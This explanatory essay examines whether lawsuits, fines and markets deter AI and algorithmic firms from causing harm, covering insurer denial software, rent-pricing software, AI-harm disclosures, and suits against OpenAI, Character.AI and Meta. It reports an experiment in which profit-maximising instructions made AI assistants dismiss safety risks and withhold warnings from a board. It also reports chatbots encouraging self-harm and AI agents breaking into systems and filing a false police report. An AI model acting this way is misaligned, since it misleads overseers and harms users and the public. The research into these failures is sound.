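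These documents show a strong financial motive but not how much the software contributed. Humana's refusals for one expensive type of hospital rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions for its reviewers, and the investigators could not establish how much Humana used automation to refuse care. An insurer that wants to refuse more care can train its staff to do it. UnitedHealth's figures also cover requests for admission, while Lokken's estate is suing because the company stopped paying for a patient who was already receiving care.

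More recent figures suggest that many refusals are mistakes. In a 2026 letter published in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, two senators cite the US health department's inspector general, who found that Humana refused 13.5% of requests for nursing-home care, up from the 6.3% that Senate staff found for 2022. According to the letter, almost all of these refusals were later overturned. Humana therefore saved less than the refusal rate suggests, but patients or their doctors had to appeal for care that Medicare covers.

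The families suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict have to show that the company broke its word about who makes decisions, so the lawsuit will not decide whether the program is accurate. Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims, several of them because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept two that rest on UnitedHealth's own policy documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the program's purpose, the savings it expected when it bought the program's maker, and how it paid and assessed the staff who recommend care (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company does not have to produce the program's data or source code, so the families may struggle to measure the program's errors themselves.

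By September 2026 no court had let the families sue on behalf of other patients. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 31 December to ask, and the case would be ready for trial in December 2027, more than five years after Lokken broke his leg. The court has since extended at least one deadline. A parallel case against the insurer Cigna is no further along, since a US District Court's *Minute Order* (2026) allows written arguments on the same question until February 2027.

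### Software that advises rival landlords

Patients know when their insurer refuses to pay and can appeal, but tenants whose rent is too high because of software can't tell from the rent that software raised it.

Suppose two landlords on the same street each own 100 flats, charge $2,000 a month and have ten flats empty. If one cuts her rent to $1,900, she fills all her flats and her income rises from $180,000 to $190,000 a month. Her rival is left with 82 tenants, and his income falls to $164,000. If he cuts his rent too, each has 94 tenants and earns $178,600. Each landlord earns more by cutting the rent, whatever the other does, so both cut. They are in the same position as Ash and Birch, the two developers who both skipped their safety tests, except that here the rivalry helps the public, because tenants pay $100 less a month and eight more households find a home.

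Now suppose both landlords take advice from the same program, which has access to their private leases. It can recommend that both keep rents at $2,000, which earns each $1,400 a month more than if both cut. If one cuts anyway, the program will have the new leases and can recommend that the other respond, which removes most of the reward for cutting. The landlords never have to speak to each other. A landlord who overpriced her flats alone would lose tenants to her neighbour, but if both overprice, the tenants pay the higher rent.

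The US Department of Justice and several states accused the Texas company RealPage of selling software that worked much like this. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, they alleged that the software set rents using private data that competing landlords shared, and that it had features designed to limit rent cuts. They also alleged that RealPage hosted meetings where competing managers exchanged sensitive information. RealPage developed the software, and large landlords such as Greystar and LivCor deployed it.

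RealPage almost certainly knew that some of its data was private, because collecting and combining that data was central to its product. But it disputes the effect on rents, insisting that its data historically pushed them lower (The Real Deal, 2025). That is possible in a weak market, where a program with data on many empty flats nearby might advise a cut sooner than a landlord would. A trial could have tested both sides' accounts against actual rents, but RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying damages (Rico, 2025), so the government's central allegation has been neither proved nor disproved.

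Under the settlement, RealPage must stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents and training its models on leases still in force. It will also stop the market surveys it used to collect such information, according to ProPublica. A court approved the deal in May 2026 (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). LivCor also accepted restrictions, in a judgment that a federal court in North Carolina had entered by 1 July (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026).

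RealPage can keep selling software that recommends rents. The law firm Taft, which advises landlords and may want to reassure them, told them in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could move forward "mostly with business as usual". If Taft is right and rents stay where they were under the new rules, either the private data never raised them, as RealPage contends, or the software can raise them about as much with public data.

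### What happens when a business tells AI to maximise profit

In both cases, outsiders are trying to work out from documents how much the profit motive affected a firm's decisions about other people. With AI models, a researcher can run the same decision with and without that motive. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) reports such an experiment with eight models from eight developers.

Each model acted as a financial assistant at a fictional maker of household cleaning products. It read one of three internal reports, rated how serious the problem was, and advised whether to alert the board. All the reports were ambiguous and included reassurance from an in-house expert. In one, the third shift had several times the near-accident rate of the other shifts, many new workers and few supervisors, but the safety manager attributed the high rate to the shift's good habit of reporting problems.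 In another, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, still one short of the number that required a report to the board. The third was about a bathroom cleaner on the borderline for a stronger warning label, which would have put off some buyers.

One version of the instructions gave the models no goal. A second made profit their "primary objective" and warned them against both raising routine matters and missing important ones. A third also listed what each kind of mistake could cost. Each of the eight models handled every report 50 times under each version, for a total of 3,600 trials. A panel of three models, one of which was also being tested, then judged whether each answer pursued the concern or dismissed it by accepting the expert's reassurance.

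The profit goal raised the share of risk-dismissing judgements by 6.8 percentage points and cut the share of answers that advised alerting the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. Listing the cost of missing a real danger helped only a little. The share of dismissive judgements still rose by 5.4 points, and 66% of answers advised telling the board. More than 99% of the models' written reasoning mentioned the risks, so the models had not overlooked them. But the share that used money as a reason to dismiss the risk rose from 24% to 36%, while the share that used money as a reason to act, for instance because an accident would be expensive, fell from 56% to 46%.

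A separate study of 3,240 trials with four of the models removed the warning about raising routine matters and varied only the goal.

| Goal given to the model | Change in risk-dismissing judgements |
|---|---|
| Maximise growth | +9.7 points |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 points |
| Use sound business judgement | +7.2 points |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 points |
| Safety only | +0.6 points |

The safety goal had no measurable effect, and adding it to the profit goal did not clearly cancel the effect of profit. According to So, this lopsided result shows a failure of alignment, because models that merely followed instructions would have become more cautious when told to put safety first. A simpler explanation is that the models already treated caution as part of the job, so the safety goal added nothing. In that case, the models followed the profit goal as an ordinary instruction, and the company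 did not realise what it was asking them to do.

The effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini became over 15 points more dismissive and DeepSeek's R1 became 12 points more dismissive, and those three account for most of the overall effect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 hardly changed. Developers can evidently build models that hardly change under this pressure, but a business has no easy way to tell which models those are.

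All eight models are older than today's best, and several are small, cheap versions. In a preliminary test, letting o4-mini reason for longer cut the effect from about 20 points to 3, so newer models that reason at length may do better. The reports were also deliberately ambiguous, so a sensible person could have dismissed some of them. When a danger was obvious, every model raised it, whatever its goal. A real company would also have people reading some of the same reports, but they may not help much if they rely on the AI's summary. Directors can be sued if they have no way of hearing about serious dangers, as Blue Bell's were after the listeria deaths. A board that installed such an assistant would have a reporting system, but one that left out some warnings without the board knowing.

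None of this requires malice. A manager who writes "maximise profitability" into an assistant's instructions probably isn't thinking about the third shift. But a firm can test for the effect in an afternoon, and if it lets AI sort its safety reports without doing so, it is choosing not to find out whether the sorting is affected.

### Whose harms companies tell investors about

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors in their filings about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be sued if they mislead them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these filings to see which AI harms companies acknowledge. They collected 9,001 incidents from public databases and found 1,901 in which a company that supplied or used the AI had made filings both before and after the incident. For each of these, they checked whether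 the company had ever mentioned that type of risk.

In half of the incidents, the company had not warned investors about the type of risk involved. Companies had disclosed the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as crashes, security holes and false answers, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. In November 2024, for instance, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the type of risk behind the first incident but not the second.

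A student or a regulator can make trouble for Google over an abusive chatbot, and other customers may leave, but readers in Turkey who lose a source of news have no obvious claim against anyone. Their loss is an externality, so it appears in neither the company's accounts nor its warnings to investors. Similarly, victims bear most of the loss from fraud, and companies had never disclosed the relevant risk in 42% of fraud incidents. Many of these incidents involved outsiders misusing the AI, such as criminals who ran scam adverts with faked videos on Facebook.

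Companies had warned of the relevant risk beforehand in 58% of incidents involving AI they supplied to others, but in only 24% of incidents involving AI they used themselves. Some deployers may rely on general warnings about faulty products, while others may not know enough about the software they bought to describe how it could go wrong.

The companies' silence is probably legal, because disclosure rules protect investors and many of these harms cost investors nothing. Disclosure is also improving. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that affected whole groups, it fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. Disclosure of harms to society hardly changed, and companies still failed to mention the type of risk in 96% of those incidents from 2024 onwards.

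Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to companies' warnings by broad type of risk. This makes companies look better, since a vague sentence about inaccurate AI could count as a warning. Companies reported the incident itself in fewer than 2% of cases. But a company may work hard on a danger that it never mentions to investors, so a missing warning doesn't prove neglect. The incidents come largely from news coverage, which over-represents big English-speaking firms. The comparison also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

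### What responsible-AI staff can change

Many companies employ people to look for harms that don't appear in the company's accounts. Researchers usually call this work "responsible AI". It includes testing whether a system treats some groups worse than others, explaining the system's decisions and recording its failures. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this work or work alongside those who do.

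Staff who work on AI fairness are in a stronger position than they were in 2019. In early studies, a developer might discover a bias by accident or raise it in casual conversation, and some companies told staff to respond to public scandals rather than look for problems. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, regular fairness tests and internal databases of user complaints. Some companies count good documentation towards performance targets, which gives careful work some of the reward that measurable work usually gets. A fairness tester in such a company can find a fault early, and can often get it fixed if the fix takes little time or money.

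They have much less influence over budgets and launch dates. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give this work a lower priority than building and releasing products. Staff often have to fit their tests into the product team's schedule, so they check for bias only superficially. When a precaution would cost money or delay a launch, senior managers frequently resist it. Start-ups give them even less support than large companies do, because the business may not survive a long delay.

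Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and people tend to think their own department deserves more money. Several of the reviewers also work for Microsoft, which sells AI. But people at many kinds of company have made the same complaint for six years, and it is consistent with how OpenAI's executives reportedly answered employees who asked for better monitoring in 2026.

Staff who want more support usually tell managers that responsible AI pays because it keeps customers' trust, protects the brand and avoids legal trouble. The argument often works, especially when a customer has asked for the precaution or a regulation requires it. It works less well for the insurer whose program guesses too many days for some patients and too few for others. An employee can easily justify fixing the long guesses, which cost the company $500,000. Fixing the short ones would cost it $400,000 in lost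 savings, so she has to claim that leaving them would cost more in lawsuits and bad publicity. If the finance department estimates those costs at $100,000, then by her own argument the company should leave the short guesses as they are.

At that point the company can still gain some of the reputation without the expense. It can run a fairness tool on a product whose fairness was never in much doubt and publish the result, while leaving the nursing-home program unchanged. Deng and colleagues cite studies of companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, and of others that followed ethical practices only where these suited the business. A company that acts on the business case only where outsiders will notice is using it as branding. A good test is whether the staff have ever changed a profitable decision.

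The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over its internal AI review board's documents about nH Predict and the names of the board's members. The documents could show whether anyone on the board questioned the program's projections and what managers did about it. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* points out that documents exchanged before a trial usually stay private, so the public may not find out soon.

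## Does causing harm cost AI firms enough to deter them?

The insurer in that example kept its short guesses because they saved $400,000, and its finance department expected lawsuits and bad publicity to cost only $100,000. If the department had expected them to cost $500,000, it would have told the staff to fix the program. As with DuPont's incinerator, a firm that cares only about money takes a precaution when

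*chance of having to pay* × *payment* > *gain from skipping the precaution*.

The maker of the voice tool gains $2 million by launching without its safeguard, and the victims lose $30 million. If they have a one in 30 chance of recovering all of it, the firm expects to pay $1 million, so it launches. It would finish the safeguard first if the victims' chance were better than one in 15, or if courts made it pay more than $60 million when they won. American courts can award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. One argument for them is that a wrongdoer who usually escapes should pay extra when caught.

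Real managers don't always follow the rule, because some have a conscience and others expect to have left before the bill arrives.

### Firms that cannot pay for the worst outcome

The rule also fails when a firm owes more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a start-up sells AI that controls the chemicals in water-treatment plants, and each year there is a 2% chance that a mistake will do $1 billion of damage. Another $5 million of testing would cut the chance to 1%. The testing is worth doing, since on average it prevents $10 million of damage. But the start-up has only $100 million, so that is the most it can lose in an accident. Testing would therefore save it only $1 million on average (1% of $100 million), which is less than the testing costs, so it doesn't test.

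The law affects how much a firm must own before testing is worthwhile. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, so testing is worthwhile only if it has more than $500 million to lose. Under negligence law, a firm that tests owes nothing because it pays only if it was careless. Testing then removes the whole 2% risk of ruin, and $250 million is enough. But this requires a judge or jury to be able to tell whether the firm tested properly.

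Insurance can encourage a firm to be careful if the insurer can check its precautions. Full cover would cost the start-up about $20 million a year without the testing and $10 million with it, so spending $5 million on tests would save it money. But a firm with $100 million has little reason to buy $1 billion of cover, which mostly protects other people. Many governments make drivers buy insurance partly for this reason. If the insurer can't check the testing, it charges the same premium either way, and an insured firm has even less reason to test than an uninsured one.

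### What Anthropic told its investors about insurance

Anthropic warned in its October prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It repeated the warning in the amended version of 10 November. Companies list remote dangers in these documents partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast.

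Anthropic's share sale valued it at about $1.5 trillion, so it could pay almost any ordinary claim. But suppose one of its models helped somebody start an epidemic that did $15 trillion of damage, close to the $16 trillion that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 for Covid-19's cost to the United States. Anthropic's shareholders could lose at most $1.5 trillion, a tenth of the damage. A precaution that removed a one-in-1,000 chance of the epidemic would prevent $15 billion of damage on average, but would save shareholders at most $1.5 billion. If the precaution cost $3 billion, shareholders would be richer without it.

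Liability does nothing to deter firms from causing human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Anthropic's founders would die too, so they have a personal reason to be careful, separate from the company's finances.

Insurers are already cautious about much smaller losses. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not buy enough insurance against new AI risks to cover what its lawsuits might cost. Insurers lack reliable records of AI accidents to base prices on. Some developers have considered setting aside investors' money instead of buying insurance. Such a fund may pay claims, but it gives no outsider a financial reason to check the firm's precautions.

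According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the public loses a source of pressure to reduce risk when insurers withdraw. For example, insurers grade how strictly American towns enforce building codes and set prices accordingly, which leads towns to enforce them. The market for AI insurance may still develop. Semafor compares AI with cyber-attacks, on which insurers lost heavily in the 2010s before they raised prices, narrowed their cover and collected better data. Trout, who works for a start-up that insures AI, says that some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks while new firms compete to cover them. Even a developed market would not help with a catastrophe too large for the whole industry to pay for.

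The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages to smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters. If a developer's agents did $5 million of damage through carelessness that also carried a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the developer would owe another $1 billion. It would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. The proposal is difficult to apply because somebody has to estimate the probability of the disaster. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, which would limit the extra payment here to less than $50 million.

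### Where the lawsuits stand

The main cases as of early December 2026 are at very different stages.

| Case | Stage | Sum | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles teenager against Meta and Google | Jury verdict, which Meta is appealing | $4.2 million from Meta | 11 minutes of Meta's 2025 revenue |
| New Mexico against Meta | Judgments, which Meta is challenging | More than $900 million | 1.6 days of Meta's 2025 revenue |
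| 47 states and others against Meta | Settlement without admission | Up to $17.1 billion over ten years | 31 days of Meta's 2025 revenue |
| Authors against Anthropic | Settlement | $1.5 billion | 8 days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Megan Garcia against Character.AI and Google | Settlement | Not public | – |
| Kentucky against Character.AI | Allegations | – | – |
| Florida and eight other states against OpenAI | Allegations | – | – |
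| Families and users against OpenAI | Allegations | – | – |
| Public Citizen and others against five developers | Allegations | None; they want a court order | – |

The verdict and judgments concern social media. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube use AI to choose what people see, but these cases don't settle what a chatbot's developer owes its users.

Comparing a payment with a firm's revenue can also mislead, because the rule compares it with what the firm gained from the conduct. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 pirated books it had downloaded. Buying them at $30 each would have cost $15 million, a hundredth of the settlement. A developer that expects a similar settlement would save money by buying the books unless it thinks its chance of being caught is below 1%, although buying and scanning them also takes time. The settlement was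 large for Anthropic, at nearly 5% of the $32 billion that Semafor says it had raised by then.

American copyright law sets a range of damages for each work, so the authors didn't have to prove how much money they had lost on each book. But a family suing over a death has to prove that the chatbot caused it.

### The claims against OpenAI

Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI in June. One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says he was healthy and near the top of his class until ChatGPT drew him, over three months, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. It should be possible to tell from the conversations how far the chatbot led him.

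Causation may be easier to prove when ChatGPT gave specific instructions. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that it wrote her a schedule for coming off the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

When a user hurts someone else, the victim also has to show that OpenAI should have prevented it. A woman is suing the company over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

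Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protected social media for decades by shielding websites from liability for what their users post. AI developers have so far had less success with this defence. A chatbot writes its own answers, and Stan reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots.

On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, which could deter executives more than a fine that falls on shareholders. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long passages of text. These suits mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely telling parents and other users that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also allege that it collected children's data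 without proper consent. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested its agents, drawing on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

A state that sues over false advertising may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so these suits could do more than the families' suits to raise the chance that OpenAI has to pay. The false-advertising suits follow the approach New Mexico used against Meta, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

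### Character.AI runs out of money

Former Google employees Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021. In 2024 they and dozens of colleagues moved to Google in a $2.7 billion deal (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Weeks later Megan Garcia sued both companies and both founders, alleging that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had taken his own life as a result of intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. The parties have since settled.

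Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 and released previously hidden parts of its complaint in October. The complaint alleges that in 2025 a chatbot insulted a user who was worried about their weight and told them to starve themselves, and that another suggested ways to self-harm. It also cites a March 2025 email to the company's help centre reporting that a chatbot had told a user to jump off a bridge. If the email is genuine, the company had a direct warning. The complaint doesn't give the users' ages, though it says some were children (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*).

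Four days after the allegations became public, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. It told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," had left it without enough cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its chief executive, Colin Adams, also blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026)). The company's product was expensive to run, so it might have failed even without lawsuits.

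Smirks and Pangs Acquisition has bid more than $32 million for Character.ai's app and models, and Disney has bid $20 million for a licence and certain legal claims, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, and state regulators have objected to the sale, which covers 21 million user accounts (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)). The buyer in a bankruptcy sale can usually take the business free of older claims, which creditors must then recover from the sale price.

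The two bids total about 2% of the Google deal. This is close to Shavell's problem, because people harmed by the app may have to share very little money with the company's other creditors, and the founders had moved to Google two years earlier. Garcia also sued Google, which has plenty of money. Suing a rich partner gives it a reason to check what a start-up does.

### What Meta agreed to pay

On 26 August 2026, about a week into a trial in Oakland, Meta settled claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict teenagers and hidden the harm. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, which is why some reports give a total of $18 billion (JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026)). Meta denies wrongdoing, and the deal needed a judge's approval.

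Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Rossini (2026, *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*) estimates that the most Meta could pay under the settlement is about 1% of the revenue it expects over the settlement's ten years.

Its income from teenagers is a better comparison. Amanda Raffoul and colleagues at Harvard and elsewhere estimated in 2023 that Instagram had earned about $4.8 billion in a year from advertising to Americans under 18. The settlement averages at most $1.7 billion a year. If the features the states objected to brought in more than about a third of that advertising income, they earned more per year than the settlement will cost. The comparison is rough because the estimate comes from a simulation and covers revenue, not profit. It also leaves out what Instagram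 later earns from teenagers who keep using it as adults.

Individuals and school districts can still sue Meta, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026) in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. The Los Angeles verdict of $4.2 million is tiny for Meta, but a thousand like it would cost $4.2 billion, and Rossini says that thousands of similar claims are pending. Meta settled with another plaintiff during jury selection in October, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

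The settlement also kept more of Meta's internal research from becoming public at trial. Those documents might have helped other victims win, so keeping them private makes Meta less likely to have to pay again.

### A suit to prevent harm before it happens

In November the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. The plaintiffs request a court order instead of damages in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. An order could prevent harm that the threat of damages can't, because it takes effect before an accident and doesn't depend on whether the firm can pay.

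The plaintiffs allege that the five developers know they can't reliably control their models and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. They list incidents in which AI agents reportedly entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Much of their case consists of the firms' own warnings, including Anthropic's passage about insurers and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly.

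The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. The California law they rely on generally requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property themselves, and the worst harms in the complaint haven't happened. A judge may also decide that legislators should choose how fast the industry moves. If the suit succeeds mainly because the firms were frank about their risks, other firms will have a reason to be less frank, at least outside the filings in which securities law requires disclosure.

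### What share prices show

An *event study* measures what a scandal costs shareholders by comparing how a company's shares moved after the news with how they would normally have moved given the rest of the market. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly reported in 2005 that companies caught breaking environmental rules lost about as much value as they had to pay in legal penalties, so damage to their reputation added almost nothing to the loss. But in a 2008 study of companies that had misstated their accounts, Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin found that lost reputation cost over seven times as much as the legal penalties. Investors and customers seem much less likely to avoid a firm for harming strangers through pollution than for cheating them.

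If AI firms are treated like polluters, concern for their reputation will do little to protect pensioners who lose money to scams that use cloned voices. There is much less evidence from AI itself. OpenAI has no public share price, and Anthropic's shares had not begun trading when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In February 2023 Alphabet's shares fell about 8% in a day, wiping some $100 billion off its market value, after an advert for Google's Bard chatbot contained a mistake about a telescope. The shares had recovered by early April. The mistake had hurt nobody, so investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft.

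Meta's shares rose when it settled with the states, which had said they would seek up to $1.4 trillion. The deal did not change Meta's system for targeting adverts. *Meta's stock rose after an $18bn settlement* (The News International, 2026) gives the rise as roughly 1%, while Techopedia cites Reuters for 2.3%. *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement is 12x the second largest* (Hong, 2026) puts the company's market value at $1.46 trillion, so the rise was worth between $15 billion and $34 billion. If nothing else moved the price, investors had been expecting the case to cost Meta that much more than the settlement, or $30 billion to $50 billion in total. The threat of a trial had therefore hurt shareholders before the settlement.

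### Fines, bills and campaign money

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. Under its AI Act, the EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% would be about $1.5 billion.

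Suppose another week of testing would cost OpenAI 1% of that week's revenue, or roughly $10 million. Avoiding a single SB 53 penalty would not justify that cost, even if OpenAI were certain to pay the penalty otherwise. Avoiding the maximum European fine would justify it if the chance of paying the fine were above about 0.7%. SB 53 also penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for causing harm, so a developer that finds a promise in its framework too expensive can publish a weaker one.

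Congress has three larger proposals before it. Transformer, a news site about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement would work even if developers could never pay for a disaster. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to third parties. This liability would help the pensioners, though a developer could still be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

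A firm can also spend money to block such laws. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums), launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. If that money had delayed a law that would cost developers billions, it would have saved them far more than the donors gave.

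So far the group's spending has achieved little. Hashim and Irwin reported less than three weeks before the November elections that the group had received no donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn $25 million after protests from OpenAI's staff, and Conway reportedly regretted contributing. The group had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who lost his congressional primary. But the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

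Other AI money supports regulation. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote SB 53. Anthropic may believe in such rules and also expect them to cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic. Hashim is openly hostile to Leading the Future, but his figures for its spending come from its official disclosures. Those figures show that the industry's political spending can fail when voters and the industry's own employees want regulation.

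### Whether lawsuits changed the products

Several firms made their products safer after being sued, but some would have done so anyway. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in early August 2025, three weeks before Adam Raine's parents sued, so their suit can't have caused that change. It promised parental controls on the day they filed. It may have been working on them already, but the suit probably affected the timing.

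The prospect of liability can be enough to deter a firm, as Anthropic's case shows. According to the judge's 2025 order in the authors' lawsuit against it, Anthropic had become less keen on pirated books for legal reasons, and it began buying and scanning printed ones before the authors sued.

Character.AI was slower. Garcia sued in October 2024, but the conversations in Kentucky's complaint took place in 2025. The company announced that it would stop open-ended chats for under-18s a year after her suit, when regulators were also asking questions. Oberoi tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour in October 2026 and couldn't. One lawsuit evidently didn't fix the problem, but several, along with the regulators, may have.

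The link is clearest at Meta, because the settlement requires the changes. Teenagers in the participating states will get a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. The apps will also hide "like" counts and mute most notifications during school hours. In an open letter to TikTok and YouTube, Meta described the changes as building on its longstanding efforts. Platformer replies that Meta signed under extreme pressure. Platformer has the better argument, because Meta could have introduced every one of these limits without a trial.

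Meta has promised the daily limit and the overnight block for only five years. If its main rivals accept similar terms, Meta will extend and tighten both restrictions and pay the states about $5 billion more. Like Ash in the earlier example, it would rather be careful if its competitors have to be too. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for the first five years. But one expert told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents may never see whether the new limits work.
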